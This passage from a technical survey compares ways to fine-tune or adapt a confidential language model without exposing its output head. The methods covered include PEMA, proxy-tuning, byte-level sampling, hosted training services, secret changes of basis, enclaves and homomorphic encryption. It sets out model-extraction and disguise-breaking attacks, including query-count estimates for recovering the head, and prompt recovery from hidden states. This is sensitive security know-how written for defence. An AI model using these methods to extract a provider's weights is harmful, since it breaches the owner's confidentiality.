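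A simpler option is to run PEMA with an open model's head instead of the confidential one. Suppose the open model has the same vocabulary as OPT-1.3B and a width of 768. The data owner gives B 768 rows instead of 2,048, so the add-on converts OPT-1.3B's hidden state into a vector that fits the smaller head. A and B together then have only 1.4 million numbers to train. Every token, even one that never appears in the customer's data, also has a row that the open model's developers trained on a large amount of text.

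Borrowing a head from an open model works only if a linear map can roughly align the two models' heads. The comparison by Lopardo and colleagues suggests that it could, although the match between the two OLMo-1B heads was far from perfect even though those models had the same core architecture. Nobody appears to have tried a borrowed head with PEMA, but it looks more promising than random rows when a suitable open model exists. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss shares most of its vocabulary with GPT-5.

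### What a private head hides

In PEMA, the model owner sends full next-token probabilities alongside each hidden state while the add-on is in use, which is enough to recover W. Keeping the head private therefore protects nothing unless the model owner also stops sending the full probabilities. *VeilTune* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in several protocols that let a model owner train its own adapter (a small set of added weights) without seeing the data owner's data. The data owner receives hidden states or predictions computed with the adapter and can use them to copy it.

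If the model owner withholds the probabilities, a customer with a private head can't compute them from h, as a customer with W could, and would have to rely on its add-on for the whole sentence. In Kim and colleagues' translation tests, quality dropped sharply when the add-on's share of the mixture was large and fixed. A private head with missing tokens would depend on the original model's probabilities even more. As a compromise, the model owner could send only the few most probable tokens, which would supply many of the missing words and make the rows of W for rare tokens slow to recover.

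Even if the model owner sends no probabilities, a good private head may come to resemble W. The model owner trained W to predict the next token from h. The loss for this task is convex when the hidden states are fixed, so if training ran long enough, W must be close to the best possible head for the model's training text. A data owner who trains a full v-by-d head on plenty of similar text minimizes the same loss on hidden states from the same model, so the new head will approach W, apart from the row offset. The match would be looser for a tied model, because its shared matrix must also work as an input embedding.

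How much a private head reveals about W also depends on its training targets. A head trained on tokens sampled from the model approaches W on any subject, provided the hidden states vary enough. A head trained on one customer's translations learns that customer's style instead, so it would reveal less about W but also be less useful for anything else. In either case, a million pairs are far too few to determine the rows of rare tokens, so a private head used without full probabilities hides much of W, but not the width d or the hidden states.

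### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning adapts a large model without hidden states or a copy of its head. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start with a small open model that has the same vocabulary as the large one. The data owner fine-tunes a copy of the small model on its private data and keeps the original as well. To choose each token, it gets the large model's logits from the model owner, runs both small models on the same text and computes

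p = softmax(z_large + z_tuned − z_untuned)

The difference between the small models' logits represents what the fine-tuning changed, and the formula applies that change to the large model. Here is an example with three tokens.

| Token | Large model | Small model, tuned | Small model, untuned | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
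| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning made the small model favour B and C over A by two points each, so the large model now prefers B. Log-probabilities would give the same answer as logits.

The researchers tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 7-billion-parameter models as the small pair. The table shows percentages, and higher is better.

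| Test and kind of tuning | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, chat tuning | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Math problems, chat tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Math problems, tuning on similar problems | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia questions, tuning on similar questions | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
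| Python functions, code tuning | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science code, code tuning | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

For chat tuning, Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, averaged over five measures. On math problems, it closed only about half the gap. Results on code were weaker still, and in three of the four comparisons, counting those with a 13-billion-parameter model, the small tuned model did better by itself than the proxy-tuned large one. A data owner should therefore test the small tuned model both alone and with the large model before paying for the large one.

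The math and trivia rows, which use task-specific tuning, are probably the best guide for a company with private data. Tuning used 7,500 math examples and 88,000 trivia examples, and proxy-tuning beat the small tuned model by 13 points on math and 7 on trivia. Proxy-tuning also led the large model to use an unusual format, with the final answer after four hash symbols, in over 99% of its answers.

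Proxy-tuning can work with much less than the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3.5 returned only the five most probable tokens, so the researchers tested proxy-tuning on multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the scores of the four answer letters. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the small model had trained on articles found by searching for the test questions, which is unusually favourable. The interface also couldn't continue a partly written reply, so the researchers couldn't use proxy-tuning to write longer text.

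The data owner reveals less during training than with PEMA, because the private data and both small models stay on its machines. Once the adapted model is in use, the model owner sees each prompt and each chosen token, and the data owner receives scores in return. The data owner could work out the width and most of W from full lists of scores, but it could not remove the unknown matrix G without hidden states. Liu and colleagues encourage companies to share output probabilities so that customers can use such methods. Sharing them would reverse the restrictions providers introduced after the extraction attacks of 2024.

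### Models with different tokenizers

Proxy-tuning adds scores token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. If one model treats "hospital" as a single token and another splits it into "hosp" and "ital", their scores don't correspond. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which is usually one letter in English text.

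Suppose the text so far ends in "ca" and only three tokens fit: "cat" with probability 0.30, "cats" with 0.05 and "car" with 0.15. These add up to 0.50. The next letter is t in "cat" and "cats", so t has probability 0.35/0.50, or 0.7, and r has probability 0.3. In practice, the text may begin with any of several token sequences. The method, ByteSampler, lists the ones the tokenizer could produce and adds up their probabilities in the same way. It works with byte-pair encoding tokenizers.

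The conversion hardly affects prediction quality. For OLMo2-1B on English text, the loss was 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for ordinary token prediction. Generating text is slower because the model takes one step per byte instead of one per token, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to proxy-tune Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of OLMo2-1B, which has a different tokenizer. Llama's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model scored 51.9% by itself. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small model. A data owner can therefore choose the small model that best suits its data, even one with a different vocabulary from the large model.

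If the data owner does the conversion to byte probabilities, it needs the model owner's tokenizer and full token probabilities, so the model owner discloses as much as in ordinary proxy-tuning. The model owner could instead do the conversion itself and return only the probabilities of the 256 possible bytes. The tokenizer would then stay on the model owner's servers, and the data owner would receive sums over many tokens instead of tens of thousands of token scores. Hayase and colleagues present ByteSampler as a way to combine models, not as a protection, and nobody appears to have measured how much the byte probabilities would reveal about W.

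### Hosted training services

Many customers upload their data to a company that fine-tunes the model for them. OpenAI is withdrawing this option. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

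Other services give the customer more control over each training step. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* documents one called Tinker. The customer sends a sequence of token numbers, the correct token at each position and a weight for how much each position counts. The service computes the loss and gradients on its own machines and returns the log-probability of each correct token. The customer never needs the output head, but the service receives all the training text.

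A customer can also use a private loss function. In a multiple-choice example from Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, the customer names the tokens for A, B, C and D, and the service returns their log-probabilities. The customer's computer calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to each log-probability, then sends the gradients back. The service uses them to calculate the gradients for the model's weights. This takes 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary training step and up to three times as long.

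The customer keeps the loss function, but the gradients can still reveal the answer, as they do in Split-and-Privatize. If B is correct and the model assigns equal probability to all four letters, the gradients are −0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, C and D.

This kind of interface would expose a confidential model to extraction by the customer. The attack by Carlini and colleagues needed logit bias to find the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens, but here the customer can get them by naming the tokens. Suppose a service allows four named tokens at each position and 1,000 positions per request. For a model the size of OPT-1.3B, the customer would need about 26,000 requests to read all 50,272 scores at slightly more than 2,048 positions, which would be enough to recover W up to G and the row offset.

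The customer would need the weights to stay the same while it collected the scores. Fireworks AI documents a call that returns the log-probabilities of chosen tokens without updating the model. Baseten's *loss functions* describes an option that records the most probable tokens while the model generates text. These features have legitimate uses in training, and they reveal no secrets when anyone can download the model, as with GLM 5.3, which Baseten supports. A company that offered the same features for a confidential model would need to treat them as access to the model's head.

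The arrangement Zmushko and colleagues study avoids this problem because it never uses the model's own head. The client sends inputs and a small set of adapter weights, receives the model's output vectors, and applies its private task head to them. It then sends back the gradient for those vectors, and the server returns the gradient for the adapter. The client never sends its labels, but the server can largely infer them. On a sentiment task, both the gradients and the trained vectors formed two clusters, one for each label, so a simple clustering program could separate the examples and the server would only have to guess which cluster was positive.

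To hide the gradients, the client splits each one into several random-looking vectors, sends them separately, and recombines the server's answers using secret weights. This gives the right result because, for fixed inputs and adapter weights, the server's answer is linear in the vector it receives. The output vectors need a separate defence. A PEMA customer with a private head does not need to hide gradients, because it trains on its own machine and sends none.

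The table lists what each side receives under these schemes.

| Scheme | What the data owner receives | What the model owner or service receives |
|---|---|---|
| PEMA with a private head and no probabilities | Tokenizer, hidden states and predicted tokens | Source texts during training; prompts and chosen tokens in use |
| PEMA with a private head and full probabilities | The same, plus enough to calculate W up to the row offset | The same |
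| Proxy-tuning with full scores | Tokenizer, and enough scores to calculate W up to G and perhaps the row offset | Nothing during training; prompts and chosen tokens in use |
| Proxy-tuning with the top five scores | Tokenizer and five scores per position | The same |
| Byte-level proxy-tuning, with conversion by the model owner | Probabilities for 256 bytes | Nothing during training; the text so far in use |
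| Hosted training that returns log-probabilities | Log-probabilities for any tokens it names | All training text, and correct answers or gradients that can reveal them |
| Hosted model with a private task head | Output vectors and adapter gradients | Inputs, adapter weights and gradients that can reveal the labels |

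## Ways to protect a head that must be shared or hosted

A company that can't rely on its customers to train private heads can either send each customer an altered version of W or keep W to itself and let customers use it through a server, secure hardware or encryption. Either way, the customer needs correct scores, which carry information about W.

### Untying the input embedding

Sending the head of a tied model also sends the input embedding E. The model owner can avoid this by training the model with two separate matrices and sending only W. The second matrix makes a model the size of OPT-1.3B about 8% larger but should hardly affect its quality.

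A customer who has only W then learns little about E. The two matrices may still share some structure, as they do in the untied OLMo-1B, but the customer would need both to fit a linear map between them. The customer could instead fit a map on a similar open model, but the resulting vectors would be in that model's coordinates and useless as inputs to the confidential model's blocks.

Untying a finished model probably protects much less. If the owner copies the tied matrix and trains the two copies separately, both will stay close to the original, because fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. Training a new head from random values may not help much, because the new head may come to resemble the tied matrix, just as a well-trained private head may come to resemble W. An owner who wants two really different matrices should therefore separate them before the main training run. Nobody appears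 to have measured how far apart the matrices move when the owner separates them later.

Untying protects only E. The customer still has an exact copy of W, with everything it reveals about the model's width, training data and origin.

### A secret change of basis

The owner can also disguise the head itself. It picks a secret invertible d-by-d matrix G, sends the customer WG⁻¹ instead of W, and sends Gh instead of each hidden state h. The scores stay the same because G cancels out:

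(WG⁻¹)(Gh) = W(G⁻¹G)h = Wh

If a head has four tokens and a width of 2, and G replaces the first entry of a vector with the sum of both entries, then the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (3, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Row the owner sends | Score, from either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The rows for A and B were at right angles, and in the disguised head they are 135 degrees apart.

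PEMA would need almost no changes to work with the disguised head. A general G stretches some directions more than others, so PEMA's reconstruction loss would penalize errors in those directions more heavily. Using a rotation for G would avoid this. For OPT-1.3B, multiplying a hidden state by G takes 4.2 million multiplications, about 0.3% of the multiplications the model already does for each token.

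The customer still learns W up to G. Carlini and colleagues recover the head in this same form from log-probabilities alone, so the disguise puts a PEMA customer in roughly the position of someone who sees only full outputs. The disguise hides the lengths of the rows, the angles between them and, in a tied model, the actual vectors that enter the first block. The customer can still read the width from the number of columns, estimate token frequencies, turn stored hidden states into full lists of probabilities, and train a copy on those lists.

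The disguise is weakest when the confidential model is derived from an open one. If fine-tuning left the head unchanged, G is the matrix that turns the disguised head back into the open model's head, and anyone who has both heads can find it by least squares. With OPT-1.3B's dimensions, each column of G has 2,048 unknowns and 50,272 equations, one for each vocabulary entry.

The customer can still recover most of what fine-tuning changed, even though a fine-tuned head doesn't fit the open one exactly. The fit loses only the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by W's columns. If the change is spread at random, that part is about 2,048/50,272, or 4%, of the change's squared size. Nobody appears to have tried this on a disguised head, though the calculation is routine.

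Changing G regularly wouldn't help much. Each new G comes with a new disguised head, and the customer can compare two disguised heads to work out how to convert hidden states from one set of coordinates to the other. Keeping one G forever is also risky, since anyone who obtains d linearly independent hidden states in both their true and disguised forms can solve for G and undo the disguise everywhere.

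Reusing secrets can weaken protection, as an attack on a related system shows. KV-Cloak protects the vectors a server stores while generating text by applying secret rotations that stay the same and a random reordering that changes each time. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, tested the attack on 3,000 real user prompts and recovered all the tokens in each protected block, though not their order. When the system changed some of its reused secrets, what the attacker had learned no longer worked on later requests. Changing secrets helped because the attacker, unlike a PEMA customer, did not receive a new matrix with each change.

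### Reordered and rescaled weights

A simpler G might only reorder the columns of W or multiply each column by a constant. Several systems use disguises like these to run a confidential model on a customer's device. They keep the secrets in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave sends disguised weights to an ordinary graphics chip for the heavy multiplication, then corrects the results.

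Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that these disguises fail if the confidential model was fine-tuned from a public one. Reordering and rescaling don't change the direction of each column, and fine-tuning barely changes it, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to the public model's with over 98% accuracy. The attacker's copies scored 1.67 times as high as copies made without access to the weights. The figure for copies made from undisguised weights was 1.70, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

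Wang and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it the following year in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Because all the columns share the same secret vector, an attacker can estimate and remove it. Without querying the model, they recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order in every test and rebuilt classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

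Adding more secret vectors weakened the attack. With 512 of them, a rebuilt sentiment classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about chance for two classes. But the attacker still recovered 99.98% of the order, and because BERT's width is 768, using 512 vectors gives up much of the saving that made the method attractive.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that one attack defeats a family of published disguises. These disguises combine reordering, rescaling, changes to a few entries, and masks built from a few secret vectors. Across four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the attacker's copies averaged 90% to 91% accuracy against every disguise. By comparison, they averaged 91.1% when the weights were exposed and 62.5% when the attacker had only a public starting model and a little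 task data.

Their own proposal also mixes columns and rows with one another, and it reduced the copies to 62.2%. They tested it only against the attack they had built for the older disguises, so an attack designed for the new one might do better.

These systems avoid stronger disguises because they require too much computation. Zhou and colleagues explain that a fully random mask would be secure, but removing its effect takes as much work as the original multiplication, so the enclave might as well do the whole calculation itself. A PEMA model owner can use a G that mixes every column with every other, because it applies G on its own servers and nobody has to undo it.

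These attacks would not work on a model trained from scratch, because there is no related public model to compare it with. But if G only reorders the columns, the length of every row and the angle between any two rows stay the same, so the customer could still look for barely trained tokens and, in a tied model, measure the distances between input vectors.

Reordering hidden states also fails to protect a user's text. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) report recovering prompts almost perfectly from the hidden states of models with public weights, even after reordering or added noise. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the same team recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts word for word against the strongest reordering they tried, depending on the model and layer.

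A PEMA customer already knows its own prompts, so the threat to it is that the other party could use this attack. Two of the broken schemes, STIP and Centaur, give a server a reordered copy of the model and withhold the input embedding, but they do send the reordered head. Thomas and colleagues point out that if the model ties its weights, the server therefore already has the embedding in the form it needs.

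### Limiting or altering the answers

The remaining protections assume the customer doesn't have W. Carlini and colleagues list several changes that would block their attack, which uses log-probabilities, or make it more expensive, but all of them make the service less useful.

The simplest protection is to remove the logit bias setting, but customers use it to force answers into a required format, and proxy-tuning uses it to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of these uses, although a patient user could still recover an approximate head from token rankings. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, including temperature and the number of tokens the model may choose from, could also leak scores if users can set them freely.

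A provider could instead limit how many logit-bias requests a user may send for any one prompt. The attack needs at least d scores per prompt, and each request reveals at most five. To hide any width up to 4,096, the limit would be about 819 requests. The provider can't base the limit on the model's true width, because the limit would then reveal it. The provider must also record every request. One person may open many accounts, and detecting this would require pooling records across users, which creates its own privacy risk.

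Request limits would do little to protect a hosted head that accepts hidden states directly. An attacker needs only 2,048 requests to read OPT-1.3B's head, while an honest customer with a million stored pairs needs far more to train its add-on. Detecting suspicious requests is also difficult, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated existing detectors.

Adding noise to the scores makes the model's answers less accurate and may still leave the width visible, as it did in Khilar's toy model. If the noise is drawn anew for each request, a user can also reduce it tenfold by repeating a request 100 times and averaging the results.

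The provider can also make a model look wider than it is by adding columns to W at right angles to the real ones and filling the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. The new columns must be large enough to look real but small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. If the random numbers change with every request, a user could probably detect the false columns by sending the same prompt many times, since only those columns would make the answers differ. Deriving the numbers from the prompt would prevent this.

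Their most thorough proposal replaces the head with two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, so the scores no longer lie in a d-dimensional space. The vector in the middle has to be longer than the vocabulary. If it were shorter, the scores would again lie in a smaller space, and the same attack would recover the second matrix. For OPT-1.3B, the second matrix would need more than 2.5 billion numbers, almost twice as many as the entire model.

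Returning only the top few tokens keeps the service more useful than most of these changes do. Subtracting the largest logit before adding any bias reduces usefulness even less, but it hides only the row offset.

### Running the head in an enclave

An enclave on the data owner's machine could run the head without letting the data owner read it. The data owner would pass in an adapted hidden state and get back probabilities or a single token.

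Enclaves are often slow because many run on ordinary processors without help from a graphics chip. Wang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50 times when a whole model runs inside one. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times, compared with 1.49 times when the enclave passes masked weights to a graphics chip. But LoRO's masks are among the disguises that Zhou and colleagues broke. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the fast disguises across the field as insecure and those with security guarantees as slow.

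Zhou and colleagues timed each step for a BERT block processing 768 tokens at once. With ArrowCloak, the block took 923 milliseconds. Transferring data took 390 milliseconds, correcting the results took 461, and disguising the data took most of the rest. The graphics chip spent only about 6 milliseconds multiplying, so a faster chip would make almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues' own method took 903 milliseconds.

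Published timings mostly cover whole blocks or whole models, not the head's matrix multiplication alone, but we can roughly estimate how long that takes. OPT-1.3B's head occupies 206 MB at two bytes per number, and the processor has to read all of it for each token, which takes about 10 milliseconds at 20 gigabytes per second. An enclave that is far too slow for the full model might therefore run the head alone at a usable speed.

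A head is harder to protect on small devices, because their secure memory is often limited to 128 MB. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting tradeoff on phones, where keeping a model's weights in secure memory makes the model respond faster but leaves less memory for everything else.

Newer designs bring the accelerator inside the protected area. *ASGARD* does this for accelerators built into existing Arm chips and reports almost no slowdown. Liu and colleagues note that mature support for protecting graphics chips this way is largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) gives limited availability as one reason many systems still send work outside the enclave.

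Even a perfect enclave protects only the stored weights. If it returns full scores or gradients, the data owner can still calculate W, as with a hosted head. The model owner could protect W better by running all of PEMA's training inside the enclave and releasing only generated tokens, but the data owner would then have to trust software it cannot fully inspect. Someone might also break the enclave itself. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues study attacks on the hardware.

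### Computing under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The data owner encrypts its adapted hidden state and sends it to the model owner, which multiplies it by W and returns encrypted scores that only the data owner can decrypt. W never leaves the model owner's servers, and the model owner learns neither the hidden state nor the scores.

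Gecko applies a small private head this way, and Wei and colleagues report total times of 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with at most 10.8 MB of traffic. Encrypting a whole image network takes about a minute per image, even in optimized systems.

Gecko's heads are much smaller than a language model's. Encryption systems typically pack 8,192 numbers together and process them at once (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025, *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*). Even with perfect packing, OPT-1.3B's head would need about 12,600 encrypted multiplications per token, so it would probably be slower than Gecko's.

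Running a complete language model under encryption is slower still. Li and colleagues trace much of the delay to nonlinear steps, which can take more than a hundred rounds of messages between the two computers. With a delay of 10 milliseconds per message, a hundred rounds add a second. This waiting time hardly depends on how many tokens are processed together, so 16 tokens took only 1.5 times as long as one. The researchers therefore had a small public model on the client's machine draft several tokens for the private model to check in one step. This made generation 2.1 to 6.0 times faster without changing what either side learns. Encrypting only the head's computation avoids most of these rounds, because Wh is linear and the data owner can apply softmax after decrypting the scores.

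*PermLLM* (2024) combines encryption with shuffling and reports inference in under three seconds for a 6-billion-parameter model. The user receives the scores in shuffled order, finds the highest one, and privately looks up which token it belongs to. The user can't match the other scores to tokens, which should block the usual calculation of W. It would also prevent PEMA from mixing two sets of probabilities, because PEMA must know which token each probability belongs to. PermLLM shuffles hidden states as well, and Thomas and colleagues found that this part of the design exposes the user's prompt.

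Encryption could make it easier to steal a hosted head, because a model owner that can't read the incoming vectors can't tell whether a customer is sending real hidden states or reading W one column at a time. Wei and colleagues assume that users send only vectors that Gecko's public encoder has produced from real inputs. They also state that ordinary queries can copy any prediction service, encrypted or not. A model owner that uses an enclave or encryption would therefore still have to limit the scores it returns.

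### Comparing the protections

In the table, "users" means people who can query the model but don't have its head.

| Protection | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | Attacks and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untying before training | The input embedding, from the data owner | 8% more parameters for OPT-1.3B | No known attack, but W stays exposed |
| Secret G that mixes all columns | The exact values in W, from the data owner | About 0.3% more computation for OPT-1.3B | Untested; an open relative of the model should reveal G |
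| Reordering and rescaling | The weights, from the device's owner | Very little computation | Broken by Wang and colleagues for models with a public relative |
| ArrowCloak | The weights, from the device's owner | 0.92 seconds per BERT block | Broken by Liu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues for models with a public relative |
| Mixing a few columns and rows | The weights, from the device's owner | 0.90 seconds per BERT block | Withstood one attack that was not designed for it |
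| No logit bias | The scores of unlikely tokens, from users | Less control over answers | Blocks the original attack; other settings may leak scores |
| Request limits | The width and W, from users | Records of every user's requests | Untested; users could open several accounts |
| Noise | The exact values in W, from users | Less accurate answers | Width still visible in a toy model; repeated requests reduce the noise |
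| False width | The true width, from users | Slightly noisier answers | Untested; repeated prompts could expose it |
| Extra nonlinear layer | The space that contains the scores, from users | Over 2.5 billion more parameters for OPT-1.3B | Untested |
| Enclave | The stored weights, from the device's owner | From almost no slowdown to 112 times slower for a whole model | Full scores reveal W; attackers may target the hardware |
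| Homomorphic encryption | The stored weights, from the data owner; the data owner's vectors, from the model owner | 0.4 to 2.2 seconds for small classifiers, probably more for a vocabulary | Full scores reveal W, and the model owner can't check the vectors |
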